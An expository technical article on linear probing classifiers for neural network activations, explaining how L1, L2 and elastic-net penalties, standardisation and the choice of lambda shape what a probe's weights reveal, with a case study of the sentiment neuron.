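# Regularisation and sparsity in linear probes: how penalties shape what a probe's weights can tell us

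## Linear probes and the question their accuracy leaves open

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to test whether that activity carries information about some property of the input, such as the sentiment of a film review or the part of speech of a word. Training the probe does not change the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to 2015 work on word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) brought it to image recognition under the name "probe". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probing classifiers among the most common tools for studying what networks represent.

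A probe gives an accuracy figure and a set of weights. Both depend on regularisation, a penalty on the weights during training, and people routinely read more into them than the method supports.

### Activations, labels and the probe itself

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The unit that produces each number is called a neuron, the number is its activation on that input, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector, h. If the layer has d neurons, h has d coordinates, and neuron 17 corresponds to the seventeenth. A language model produces one vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and 4,096 neurons is a common layer width.

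To probe for sentiment, a researcher collects texts labelled as positive (1) or negative (0). She runs each text through the network and stores an activation vector from one layer, often the vector at the last token. She trains the probe on some of the examples and sets the rest aside. Probing papers usually report held-out accuracy, which is the share of the set-aside examples whose labels the probe predicts correctly.

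For a property with two values the usual probe is logistic regression:

probability that the label is 1 = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight per neuron, b is a number called the bias, and w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. For a toy layer of three neurons with h = (2, 0, 1), w = (1.5, −0.5, −1) and b = −0.5, w·h + b = 3 − 0 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe predicts "positive" with 82% confidence. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). With more than two labels, each label gets its own weight vector and bias, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Alain and Bengio note that this training problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

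One reason to keep the probe linear is that it then measures how easily information can be extracted from a layer. A deep layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layers before it, but it can make that information easier to extract. When Alain and Bengio put linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object in a photograph fell almost without interruption, from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers. A sufficiently powerful probe would obscure these differences between layers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the input in full, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

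### Predictable, located, used

Suppose the sentiment probe reaches 88% held-out accuracy. We might then say that the network "represents sentiment", which could mean at least three things: that sentiment is predictable from the activations, that particular neurons carry it, or that the network uses it to produce its output.

Accuracy measures how well a probe can predict a property from a network's representations, and even that is hard to judge without a baseline. Belinkov lists the usual ones: always guessing the most common label, a probe on simpler word vectors, and a probe on a network with random weights. Probes on random networks often do surprisingly well. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network, so 98% accuracy on that task is very weak evidence of what a network learned in training. A low score doesn't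 show that the property is absent, since the network may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A probe's accuracy does not show which neurons carry the property. Rotating the whole space of activation vectors, and w along with it, leaves every product w·h unchanged, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. Yet each coordinate is now a mixture of all the old neurons. A claim about individual neurons (an attribution) therefore has to draw on the weights, which Dalvi and colleagues used in 2019 to pick out neurons. But if two neurons always rise and fall together, the training data cannot determine which of them should get the weight.

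A probe is trained after the network and separately from it, so its training doesn't test whether later layers use the information it finds. Testing that requires an intervention, and Belinkov describes two with different results. Elazar and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, projected the directions the probes had found out of the activations, and measured how well the language model still predicted text. Removing a property that a probe decoded accurately did not reliably cause a large drop in performance. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) instead nudged a language model's activations along the gradients of a probe for subject–verb agreement, and the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement. Presumably some decodable properties matter to the network and some do not. A null result doesn't settle whether the network uses a property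 either, because, as Barez and colleagues observe, the network may hold a second copy of whatever the experimenter removed. They therefore accept probe accuracy as evidence that a property is present, and as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that the model uses the property.

### A linear probe can have a lot of capacity

The capacity of a family of probes is the range of input-to-label mappings that it can fit. Linear probes have fairly low capacity in two dimensions, but not in 4,096.

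A linear probe fits n training examples perfectly if its weights w and bias b make w·h + b equal +1 on every example with label 1 and −1 on every example with label 0, where h is the example's d-dimensional activation vector. These conditions are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. If the activation vectors are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line or four in one plane, and n is at most d + 1, then the equations are independent and have a solution whatever the labels are.

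A researcher could flip a coin for each of 1,000 texts and train a probe on 4,096 neurons to predict the results. Fitting the probe would mean solving 1,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns (one weight per neuron plus a bias), so it can reach 100% accuracy on its training data. On new texts with new coin flips it will score about 50%, because the flips are unrelated to the texts.

Nor does the capacity vanish at d + 1 examples. A counting theorem that goes by the name of the information theorist Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, gives the exact number of labellings that a linear classifier with a bias can fit:

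2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a compact proof by adding one point at a time. If some separating plane for the old points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the count for n + 1 points in d dimensions is the count for n points in d dimensions plus the count for n points in d − 1.

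When n is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^n, which is every possible labelling. At n = 2(d + 1), it gives exactly half of them. For the 4,096-neuron layer, that halfway mark is 8,194 examples, which is fairly large for a probing dataset. Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook *Neural Smithing*, explain that when d is large, a linear classifier can fit almost every random labelling below the mark and almost none above it. They warn that generalisation may be poor with fewer than about 2d examples, since the training points will probably be separable even if the rule behind the labels is not linear.

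The training data can also leave a probe's predictions on new texts undetermined, which matters more for interpreting its weights. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), an early report on these results, calls a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training data can put it on either side. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, because 1,001 points are still well under the limit and a hyperplane can fit them with either label on the new point. This holds for both real sentiment labels and coin flips. The probe's prediction on a new text then depends on which of the many perfectly fitting hyperplanes the training procedure picks.

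The theorem's guarantee may not apply to real activations, which need not be in general position. If the 1,000 vectors all lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, the guarantee would cover at most 51 points. Real labels are not random either. Two well-separated clusters stay linearly separable however many points they contain, and a sensible training procedure will put the boundary between them. The theorem bounds what a probe could fit, and a probe that scores 95% on new data has clearly learned something. But a probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels is still a practical concern. Alain and Bengio found that some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, have a few million features, and warned that a probe able to fit random labels on them would give meaningless measurements. Their remedies included probing only a random subset of the features.

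### Overfitting, and learning the task

The coin-flip probe overfits, fitting chance patterns in the training set that do not recur in new data. Testing on held-out data is standard practice because it exposes this at once.

A probe can also fail without lowering held-out accuracy. Consider a part-of-speech probe on a layer close to the network's input, where each activation vector mostly reflects the current word. Suppose the layer gives every occurrence of a word the same vector and contains no information about grammar. The probe can still learn a lookup table from its labelled examples, in which "the" is a determiner and "pizza" is a noun. New sentences mostly reuse old words, so the table works on them too. Held-out accuracy is high, but the grammatical information came from the labels. Hewitt and Liang raise this concern when they ask whether a probe has just "learned the task".

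The separability result shows why more data need not help here. This layer has only as many distinct points as there are distinct words, however many sentences the training set contains. With 4,096 neurons, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 words in general position, even if the training set has a million sentences that use only those words. Hewitt and Liang therefore argue that the usual practice of regularising until training and test accuracy agree is not sufficient. Their alternative is the control task, which gives each word a random label and measures how well the probe memorises it.

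Whether it is a problem for a probe to learn the task itself depends on the question being asked. In ordinary classification, the source of the accuracy doesn't matter. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the aim of a probing study as measuring the "easiness to decode" a property. A probe that supplies the mapping itself confounds that measurement. Some researchers disagree with this aim. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues (2020) think the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That seems right if the goal is to measure information, because the activations in the example determine the word, and the word largely determines its part of speech. But then the result is no evidence that the network computes anything about grammar, which is usually the claim that made the experiment interesting.

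Another, simpler weakness of held-out data is that they normally come from the same source as the training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts scored around 99% on prompts from their own dataset but much lower on prompts from others, which suggests that they had learned something other than malice.

### What regularisation is for

Regularisation is an explicit way to choose among weight vectors when infinitely many fit the training data equally well. Typically the researcher adds a penalty to the training error, equal to a measure of the weights' size multiplied by a number λ, the penalty strength. An L2 penalty favours many small weights, and an L1 penalty favours few non-zero ones. People use such penalties for three purposes. The first is better prediction, because a probe that fits less of the noise in its training set usually does better on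 new data. The second is attribution, because a weight vector with only a handful of non-zero entries looks like a list of the neurons that carry the property. The third is to limit the probe's capacity, so that it has less room to learn the task by itself. Most software tunes λ for held-out accuracy, which serves prediction, but there is no general reason why the same λ should also pick out the right neurons or stop a probe from memorising a vocabulary.

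## What L1 and L2 penalties do to a probe's weights

The effect of a penalty is easiest to work out for a probe that predicts a number by least squares, because simple formulas then give its weights. Logistic probes have no such formulas, but the penalties act on them in much the same way. Suppose that each neuron's activation and the label y have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training examples, which makes the best bias zero. The L2 penalty (ridge) leads to the weights that minimise

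½ × average of (y − w·h)² + (λ/2) × sum of w²

and the L1 penalty (lasso) to the weights that minimise

½ × average of (y − w·h)² + λ × sum of |w|

The factors of ½ simplify the derivatives, but they also affect what a given λ means. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, leave out the ½ on the error, so their lasso formula has λ/2 where the one below has λ. A value of λ copied from one paper into another paper's code may therefore give a different penalty strength.

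### Uncorrelated neurons

When no two neurons are correlated, the loss splits into a separate problem for each neuron. If c is a neuron's correlation with the label, its share of the squared-error term is ½w² − cw, and without a penalty its best weight is simply c. Ridge adds (λ/2)w². The derivative becomes w − c + λw, which is zero at

w = c / (1 + λ)

With the lasso, the derivative for a positive weight is w − c + λ, which is zero at w = c − λ. That only works if c is larger than λ. If c lies between −λ and λ, moving the weight away from zero in either direction raises the penalty faster than it lowers the error, so the minimum is at exactly zero. A formula that covers both signs is

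w = sign(c) × max(|c| − λ, 0)

If four neurons have correlations of (0.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05) with the label, ridge with λ = 1 gives weights of (0.4, 0.15, 0.05, 0.025). The lasso with λ = 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0).

Ridge has halved every weight, which leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so a classifier that uses only the sign of w·h would make the same decisions. The lasso has shrunk each weight by 0.2, stopping at zero, and the first neuron's weight has gone from under three times the second's to six times. Ridge never shrinks a weight all the way to zero because the slope of w² approaches zero as w does, so shrinking an already small weight further barely reduces the penalty. The slope of |w| stays the same however small w gets, so the lasso can bring a weight to exactly zero.

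The third and fourth neurons correlate with the label, but by less than λ, so their zero weights don't mean that they are unrelated to the property.

### Near-duplicate neurons

Neurons in a real layer are correlated, and the weights then depend on one another. Consider two neurons that are almost copies, with a correlation of 0.98 between them and correlations of 0.80 and 0.78 with the label. Setting the derivatives to zero now gives two equations in two unknowns. Without a penalty they are

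w₁ + 0.98w₂ = 0.80
0.98w₁ + w₂ = 0.78

and their solution is about (0.90, −0.10). The second neuron is nearly as good a predictor as the first, yet it gets a small weight with the wrong sign. Ridge adds λ to the coefficient of w₁ in the first equation and of w₂ in the second. An elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed, uses both penalties, λ₁ × sum of |w| and (λ₂/2) × sum of w². The table shows what each does to the pair, and what happens if the two correlations with the label trade places.

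| Penalty | Weights for correlations (0.80, 0.78) | Weights for correlations (0.78, 0.80) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.90, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.90) | 0.360 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | (0.46, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.46) | 0.368 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | (0.70, 0) | (0, 0.70) | 0.370 |
| Elastic net, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 | (0.42, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.42) | 0.384 |
| Elastic net, λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ = 1 | (0.24, 0.22) | (0.22, 0.24) | 0.480 |

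Subtracting one equation from the other explains the odd unpenalised weights. The gap between the two weights equals (0.80 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.98 + λ), where λ is the ridge penalty. With no penalty this is 0.02/0.02, so a difference of 0.02 in correlation becomes a difference of 1 in the weights. With λ = 0.1 the gap is 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17, while the sum of the weights falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. Ridge mostly shrinks the gap because the difference between the two neurons' activations varies very little across examples, and so affects the predictions only when the weights are large.

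The lasso gives all the weight to one neuron. If the two neurons are equally good predictors of the property in general, which one gets the weight depends on chance variation in the sample, and a new sample may move the entire weight of 0.70 to the other. Two researchers could then publish different "sentiment neurons" from the same layer, with the same accuracy. Zou and Hastie prove that when two neurons are exact copies, the lasso has no unique solution, because any split of the weight between them is equally good, whereas any strictly convex penalty, such as ridge or the elastic net, gives them equal weights. They also point out that when neurons outnumber examples, the lasso selects at most as many neurons as there are examples. With 1,000 texts and a layer of 4,096 neurons, it would select at most 1,000, however many carry the property.

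The elastic net keeps the lasso's ability to set weights to zero, and its L2 part makes correlated neurons enter or leave the probe together. For uncorrelated neurons, each weight is the lasso's weight divided by 1 + λ₂. Zou and Hastie prove that if two neurons with correlation ρ have weights of the same sign, the weights differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂ times a measure of the label's size, which is 1 for a standardised label. With ρ = 0.98 and λ₂ = 1, the bound is 0.2, and the actual gap in the table is 0.02. At λ₂ = 0.1, the bound is 2, which is too loose to be useful.

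In the table's last row, both penalties shrink the weights, which raises the error to 0.48. Zou and Hastie therefore multiply the fitted weights by 1 + λ₂, which here gives (0.48, 0.44) and brings the error back down to 0.39.

The better penalty depends on what a researcher expects to find. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) describe L1 as suited to finding a few specialised neurons, and L2 as suited to finding groups that encode a property jointly. They used several methods to rank neurons in BERT, a language model, for part of speech, and compared each method's top neurons with those of the others. The average overlap (neurons in common divided by neurons on either list) was 0.24 for L1 and 0.18 for L2, against 0.02 for a random ranking. The choice of penalty evidently has a large effect on which neurons rank highest.

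### A neuron that only cancels noise

A researcher can detect instability by retraining the probe on new data and checking whether it picks out the same neurons. A second problem remains however much data the researcher collects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* for classifiers trained on brain recordings. These classifiers are effectively linear probes.

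Suppose the first neuron's activation is the property plus some noise, x₁ = s + n, and the second neuron's activation is the same noise alone, x₂ = n. The property and the noise are independent, each with variance 1, and the label is s. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, with weights (1, −1), and recovers the property perfectly. The second neuron's weight is as large as the first's, even though its activation on its own carries no information about the property. Standardising x₁, which has variance 2, would change the weights slightly, but the second neuron would still have a large one.

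A sparse probe might seem to be the cure. With the lasso, the equations for the pair are

2w₁ + w₂ = 1 − λ
w₁ + w₂ = λ

as long as w₁ is positive and w₂ negative, and so w₁ = 1 − 2λ and w₂ = 3λ − 1. At λ = 0.1 the weights are (0.8, −0.7). The noise neuron drops out only when λ reaches 1/3. The probe's output is (1 − 2λ)s + λn, so its mean squared error is 5λ², which has grown from zero to 5/9 by the time x₂ is gone. That is more than half the variance of the label. The lasso keeps the noise neuron for as long as it does because the neuron is useful for prediction.

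The uninformative unit can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes have different means on one channel and the same mean on a second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal linear classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first, which raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. A non-zero weight on a neuron therefore does not necessarily mean that the neuron carries the property.

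### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose reporting an activation pattern instead of the weights. For a single probe, a neuron's entry in the pattern is the covariance, across examples, between its activation and the probe's output. Dividing by the variance of the output fixes the scale. The weights describe how to combine the neurons to extract the property, whereas the pattern describes how strongly each neuron varies with the probe's output. Regressing each neuron's activation on the probe's output gives the same pattern.

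The probe with weights (1, −1) outputs s, which has covariance 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which is correct.

To test this at a larger scale, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in two corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in one of those corners and in a third. They trained logistic classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2, with λ chosen by cross-validation. For the activation patterns, the correlation was 0.96 to 0.99 whichever classifier they came from. All the weight vectors had large entries in the corner that held only the distractor, and those entries were so consistent across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

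The paper concludes from this that regularisation cannot make weights interpretable. That is a little stronger than its results support, since both penalties brought the weights noticeably closer to the truth, though still with a false region. For sparse probes, the most important part of the conclusion is that sparse weights do not imply a sparse pattern. In the two-neuron example, the lasso at λ = 1/3 puts all its weight on x₁, so its output is (s + n)/3. The covariance of that output is 2/3 with x₁ and 1/3 with the noise neuron. The noise neuron has a weight of zero, but its entry in the pattern is now half as large as that of the neuron that carries the property.

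The same numbers show a weakness of patterns. The noise neuron appears in this pattern because the probe failed to remove the noise. Haufe and colleagues warn that any noise left in the output will also appear in the pattern, and they suggest checking held-out accuracy before interpreting it. A pattern also can't separate two properties that tend to occur together. If positive reviews in the dataset are also longer, neurons that track length will appear in the pattern for sentiment.

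For an unpenalised least-squares probe, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each neuron with the label, which a researcher could compute one neuron at a time without training a probe. So the most trustworthy map of where a property appears doesn't depend on the probe's ability to combine neurons. The weights are still useful, because the noise neuron is necessary for reading out the property accurately, and a later layer that extracts the property might well subtract it in the same way. A researcher should look at sparse weights to find the smallest set of neurons from which the property can be decoded, and at the pattern to find which neurons vary with the property.

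### Rotation, and what sparsity assumes

An L2 penalty treats every direction in activation space alike, because rotating a vector leaves its sum of squares unchanged. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves that retraining an L2-regularised logistic regression on rotated activations rotates its weights in the same way, so its predictions stay the same. The L2 penalty therefore involves no assumption that individual neurons are meaningful.

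The L1 penalty favours directions that lie on few neurons. A weight vector of length 1 that lies entirely on one neuron has an L1 norm (the sum of its absolute weights) of 1. If a vector of the same length is spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, each weight has an absolute value of 1/64 and the L1 norm is 4,096/64 = 64. A typical random direction has an L1 norm of about 51. At a given λ, reading out a property that lies along a random direction therefore incurs about 50 times the penalty of reading out one that lies on a single neuron, even if both are equally easy to decode.

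Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, the first with a correlation of 0.8 with the label and the second with none. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees preserves the information in the layer, but gives each new coordinate a correlation of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. Ridge with λ = 1 gives a weight vector of length 0.4 both before and after the rotation. The lasso with λ = 0.6 gives the first neuron a weight of 0.2 before the rotation, but sets both weights to zero afterwards because 0.57 is below the cut-off of 0.6.

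When the assumption is right, L1 can need far fewer training examples than a rotation-invariant method. Ng proves that if a small number of features suffice to predict the label, the number of examples L1 logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For any rotation-invariant method, there are problems with a single relevant feature where the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to the total number of features. Such a method treats all directions alike, so it cannot benefit from the relevant direction lying along an axis.

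Ng also ran the comparison on synthetic data, with 100 training examples, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in total. As the number of features grew, the L1 classifier's error stayed low, while the L2 classifier's error rose rapidly towards 50%, which is chance. Ng generated the labels from a single coordinate, so the experiment shows how much L1 helps if properties lie on individual neurons, but not whether they do. Work on k-sparse probes for the Pythia language models discusses why neurons might be a meaningful basis.

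### A very strong L2 penalty

For a least-squares probe with a large λ, the ridge term outweighs the correlations between neurons, and each weight approaches its neuron's covariance with the label, divided by λ. In the noise-cancelling example, ridge gives the second neuron a weight of −1/(1 + λ) times the first neuron's. That ratio is −1 without a penalty, −1/2 at λ = 1 and −1/11 at λ = 10, so the direction of the weights approaches the correct pattern, (1, 0), as λ grows. This probably explains why L2 weights came closer to the true pattern than the other weight vectors in Haufe and colleagues' simulation.

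Something similar happens to a logistic probe. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe's predicted probabilities all approach the overall share of positive labels, p. At w = 0, the gradient of the average error with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activation vectors of the two classes. Setting the gradient of the full loss to zero, with a penalty of (λ/2) × sum of w² and none on the bias, gives approximately

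w = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / λ

With balanced classes, p(1 − p) is ¼. Under a strong L2 penalty, the weight vector becomes very short but points along the difference of class means, so a neuron's weight depends only on its own mean in each class. *A Matrix-Operation Fast Approximated Solution for Logistic Regression with Strong L2 Regularization* (Xie, Yu and Deng, 2019) derives the same limit and a more accurate approximation that accounts for correlations between neurons.

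Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, reach this result geometrically. A classifier's loss depends on each example's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of w. When w is long, only misclassified examples contribute much to the loss, so training mainly corrects them. When w is short, the loss is nearly linear in this distance across the whole dataset, so training maximises the examples' average distance from the boundary, counting distances on the wrong side as negative. The resulting boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two class means.

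Tanay and Griffin then trained support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, on pairs of handwritten digits, using 81 values of λ. With a strong penalty, the boundary was parallel to that of a classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class mean. As they weakened the penalty, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the images vary little, the fit to the training data improved, and the weights became hard to interpret. Test error was lowest at an intermediate λ.

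Language-model probes show the same trade-off between accuracy and a stable direction. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared an L2 logistic probe with the plain difference of means on six language models and six datasets. The logistic probe was more accurate by an average of about 4 percentage points at each model's best layer and about 7 over all layers. On half of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, they also retrained both methods 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time. Averaged over layers, the difference-of-means direction changed less between runs than the logistic probe's. Fan and colleagues found that the difference of means, taken neuron by neuron, also agreed best with other ways of ranking neurons, with an average overlap of 0.27. This agreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is right, but it fits the algebra, because strong L2 penalties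 and activation patterns both lead to covariances with the label.

### Why neurons must be standardised first

Both penalties depend on the scale of the activations. If a neuron's activations are ten times smaller, it needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect on the output, which makes the L1 penalty on that weight ten times larger and the L2 penalty a hundred times larger.

For raw activations and a standardised label, the lasso's cut-off applies to a neuron's covariance with the label, which is its correlation multiplied by its standard deviation. Suppose two neurons are uncorrelated with each other. The first has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its covariance is 0.08. The second has a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, so its covariance is 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the lasso gives the first neuron a weight of zero and the second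 a weight of 0.2, even though the first predicts the label much better.

The usual fix is to subtract each neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Gao and colleagues do this so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of λ. They compute the means and standard deviations on the training set alone to avoid leaking test-set information into the probe.

Standardising makes a neuron that barely varies, perhaps because it does nothing, count as much as any other. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, so an L2 probe that standardises each neuron first is no longer invariant to rotation. Ng notes a similar exception for principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along their main directions of variation. "The weight of neuron 17" also becomes ambiguous, because the weight for raw activations equals the standardised weight divided by the neuron's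 standard deviation, and the two versions can rank neurons differently. Under a very strong L2 penalty, for example, the standardised weights are proportional to the difference of means divided by the standard deviation. Converted back to raw activations, they are proportional to the difference of means divided by the variance, rather than to the plain difference of means.

### Choosing λ

Without a penalty (λ = 0), a logistic probe often has no finite solution. If a hyperplane separates the training data, as one nearly always can when neurons outnumber examples, each doubling of the weights and bias lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Any positive λ makes the solution finite, which Gao and colleagues give as a reason to use an L2 penalty.

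Most researchers choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, train the probe on four of them with each candidate λ, measure its error on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They then pick the λ with the lowest average error. Ng uses a simpler version with a single held-out part, and so do Gao and colleagues, who then retrain on all the data except the test set, scaling λ down slightly to allow for the larger number of examples. Tuning λ this way, rather than fixing it, made their probe about 3 points more accurate and its direction more stable.

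A probe trained with the λ that predicts best can still put weight on the wrong neurons. In the noise-cancelling example, the error is 5λ², so cross-validation would favour the smallest λ tested and leave the noise neuron with nearly its full weight. For the near-duplicate pair, the unpenalised, ridge and lasso probes all have errors between 0.36 and 0.37, although their weights imply quite different conclusions about which neuron matters.

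Even when all the neurons are uncorrelated, the best λ for prediction gives non-zero weights to some neurons unrelated to the property. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and one neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with the label while 100 others are unrelated to it. By chance, each unrelated neuron will typically have a sample correlation with the label of about 0.02, positive or negative. Raising λ removes more of these neurons but also shrinks the good neuron's weight further. If no two neurons correlate in the sample, the expected error on new data is lowest at a λ of about 0.037. About five of the unrelated neurons will exceed that cut-off, so the probe will have about six non-zero weights, only one of them on the good neuron. More data won't reduce the number of spurious weights, because the chance correlations and the best λ shrink at the same rate.

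In that example, a λ of about 0.06 would exclude all 100 unrelated neurons in nine samples out of ten and raise the mean squared error by only about 0.002. A researcher who cares about attribution can therefore use a stronger L1 penalty than cross-validation would select, although this does not address noise-cancelling neurons and may remove weak but genuine ones. But Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) report in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* that some high L1 settings left a few very focused neurons and a probe that performed very badly. They chose their penalties with a score that also measures how well the top-ranked neurons predict on their own.

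## The sentiment neuron: a single unit found with an L1 penalty

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found one of the best-known neurons in interpretability research because they wanted better accuracy from few labels and switched to an L1 penalty. Their paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, describes a recurrent network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text step by step and updates a single vector of activations, called its state. This one was a type of LSTM, in which gates control how much of its old value each unit keeps at each step. It had one layer of 4,096 units, read one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and was trained only to predict the next byte. Training took about a month on four graphics processors and used no sentiment labels.

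Radford's team ran the network over each text, took the network's state after the last byte, squeezed each value into the range −1 to 1, and trained a logistic probe to classify the text from the resulting 4,096 numbers. Earlier work with the same set-up had used an L2 penalty, but the team switched to L1 because it did better with very few labelled examples. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, their probe reached 91.8%, against a previous best of 90.2%. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, reports that the L1 probe needed 11 labelled sentences to match a convolutional network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the best earlier system.

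### From a sparse probe to one unit

OpenAI noticed while training these probes that the probes "used surprisingly few of the learned units". That alone is weak evidence about the network, because a lasso probe selects at most as many units as it has training examples. With 11 labelled sentences, it would use at most 11 units regardless of how the layer represented sentiment.

The advantage of L1 over L2 is better evidence, because Ng's theorem predicts it when only a few of the features matter. Radford and colleagues cite the theorem as a clue to what the network had learned. They then compared the contributions of individual units on several datasets and found one that followed sentiment closely.

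*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* tested the sentiment neuron on IMDB, a dataset of full-length film reviews. The unit's activations at the end of each review formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this activation classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, and a probe on all 4,096 units classified 92.88%. The paper concludes that the unit holds almost all the sentiment information that the network retains.

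An informal check on other data gave a similar result. In the blog post *Sentiment Neuron*, Chada (2017) trained an L1 probe on the released network's activations for about 600,000 Yelp reviews. One unit had by far the largest weight, followed by several with smaller weights. Predicting "positive" whenever that unit's value was above zero gave about 93.67% accuracy, compared with 94.86% for an L2 probe on all the units. Chada describes the one-unit rule as needing no training, which is true of the threshold, but he had used labels to choose the unit from the network's 4,096.

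Radford and colleagues also used Yelp reviews, and their probe's accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Ten thousand times as much data raised it by little more than one percentage point. They attribute this ceiling partly to the difference between product and business reviews. An early plateau is also to be expected if a probe mostly has to learn which unit to use and which sign to give it.

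Nothing in the training objective requires a single unit to represent sentiment. "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" calls the reason an open question, but offers the guess that an LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, may encourage the network to represent features in single units. If so, this network was unusually well suited to an L1 penalty.

### Fixing the unit during generation

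The network can also generate reviews by repeatedly sampling the next byte. Radford and colleagues did this with the sentiment unit held at +1 or −1 at every step. The samples they print are enthusiastic at +1 and mostly complaints at −1, although one of the −1 samples opens "Great little item" and others mix praise with criticism. They suggest that the praise in the −1 samples may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

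Because this experiment intervenes on the network, it is good evidence that the unit influences the sentiment of the output. But the paper doesn't measure the size of the effect, since it shows samples without classifying them. It also doesn't compare them with samples generated while another unit is fixed. Chada tried fixing unit 801, one of the units with smaller weights. Holding it at −1 produced a text that begins "This is the greatest movie ever!", and he thought the unit had some connection with sentiment. One sample is very weak evidence, but it is a reason to compare the effects of fixing different units.

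Steering also does not show that the network depends on the unit. Forcing a unit to an extreme value can push the output towards praise or complaint even if the network could work without that unit.

### Deleting the neuron and retraining the classifier

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses without the sentiment neuron. Using the released network, they retrained the classifier on the activations of the other 4,095 neurons, and trained another classifier on the sentiment neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used MR, another set of short film reviews, and CR, a set of customer reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

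| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest infer that the neuron can hinder classification. But the test set has fewer than 2,000 sentences, so the rise amounts to about two sentences, and the paper gives no error bars. They also deleted each of the other neurons in turn, retraining each time. The best of these classifiers reached 92.15% on SST, which is about seven more correct sentences than with all the neurons. This is the highest of some 4,000 scores, so chance could easily account for the gain. Deleting several of the apparently harmful neurons together did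 not substantially improve accuracy, which also suggests chance.

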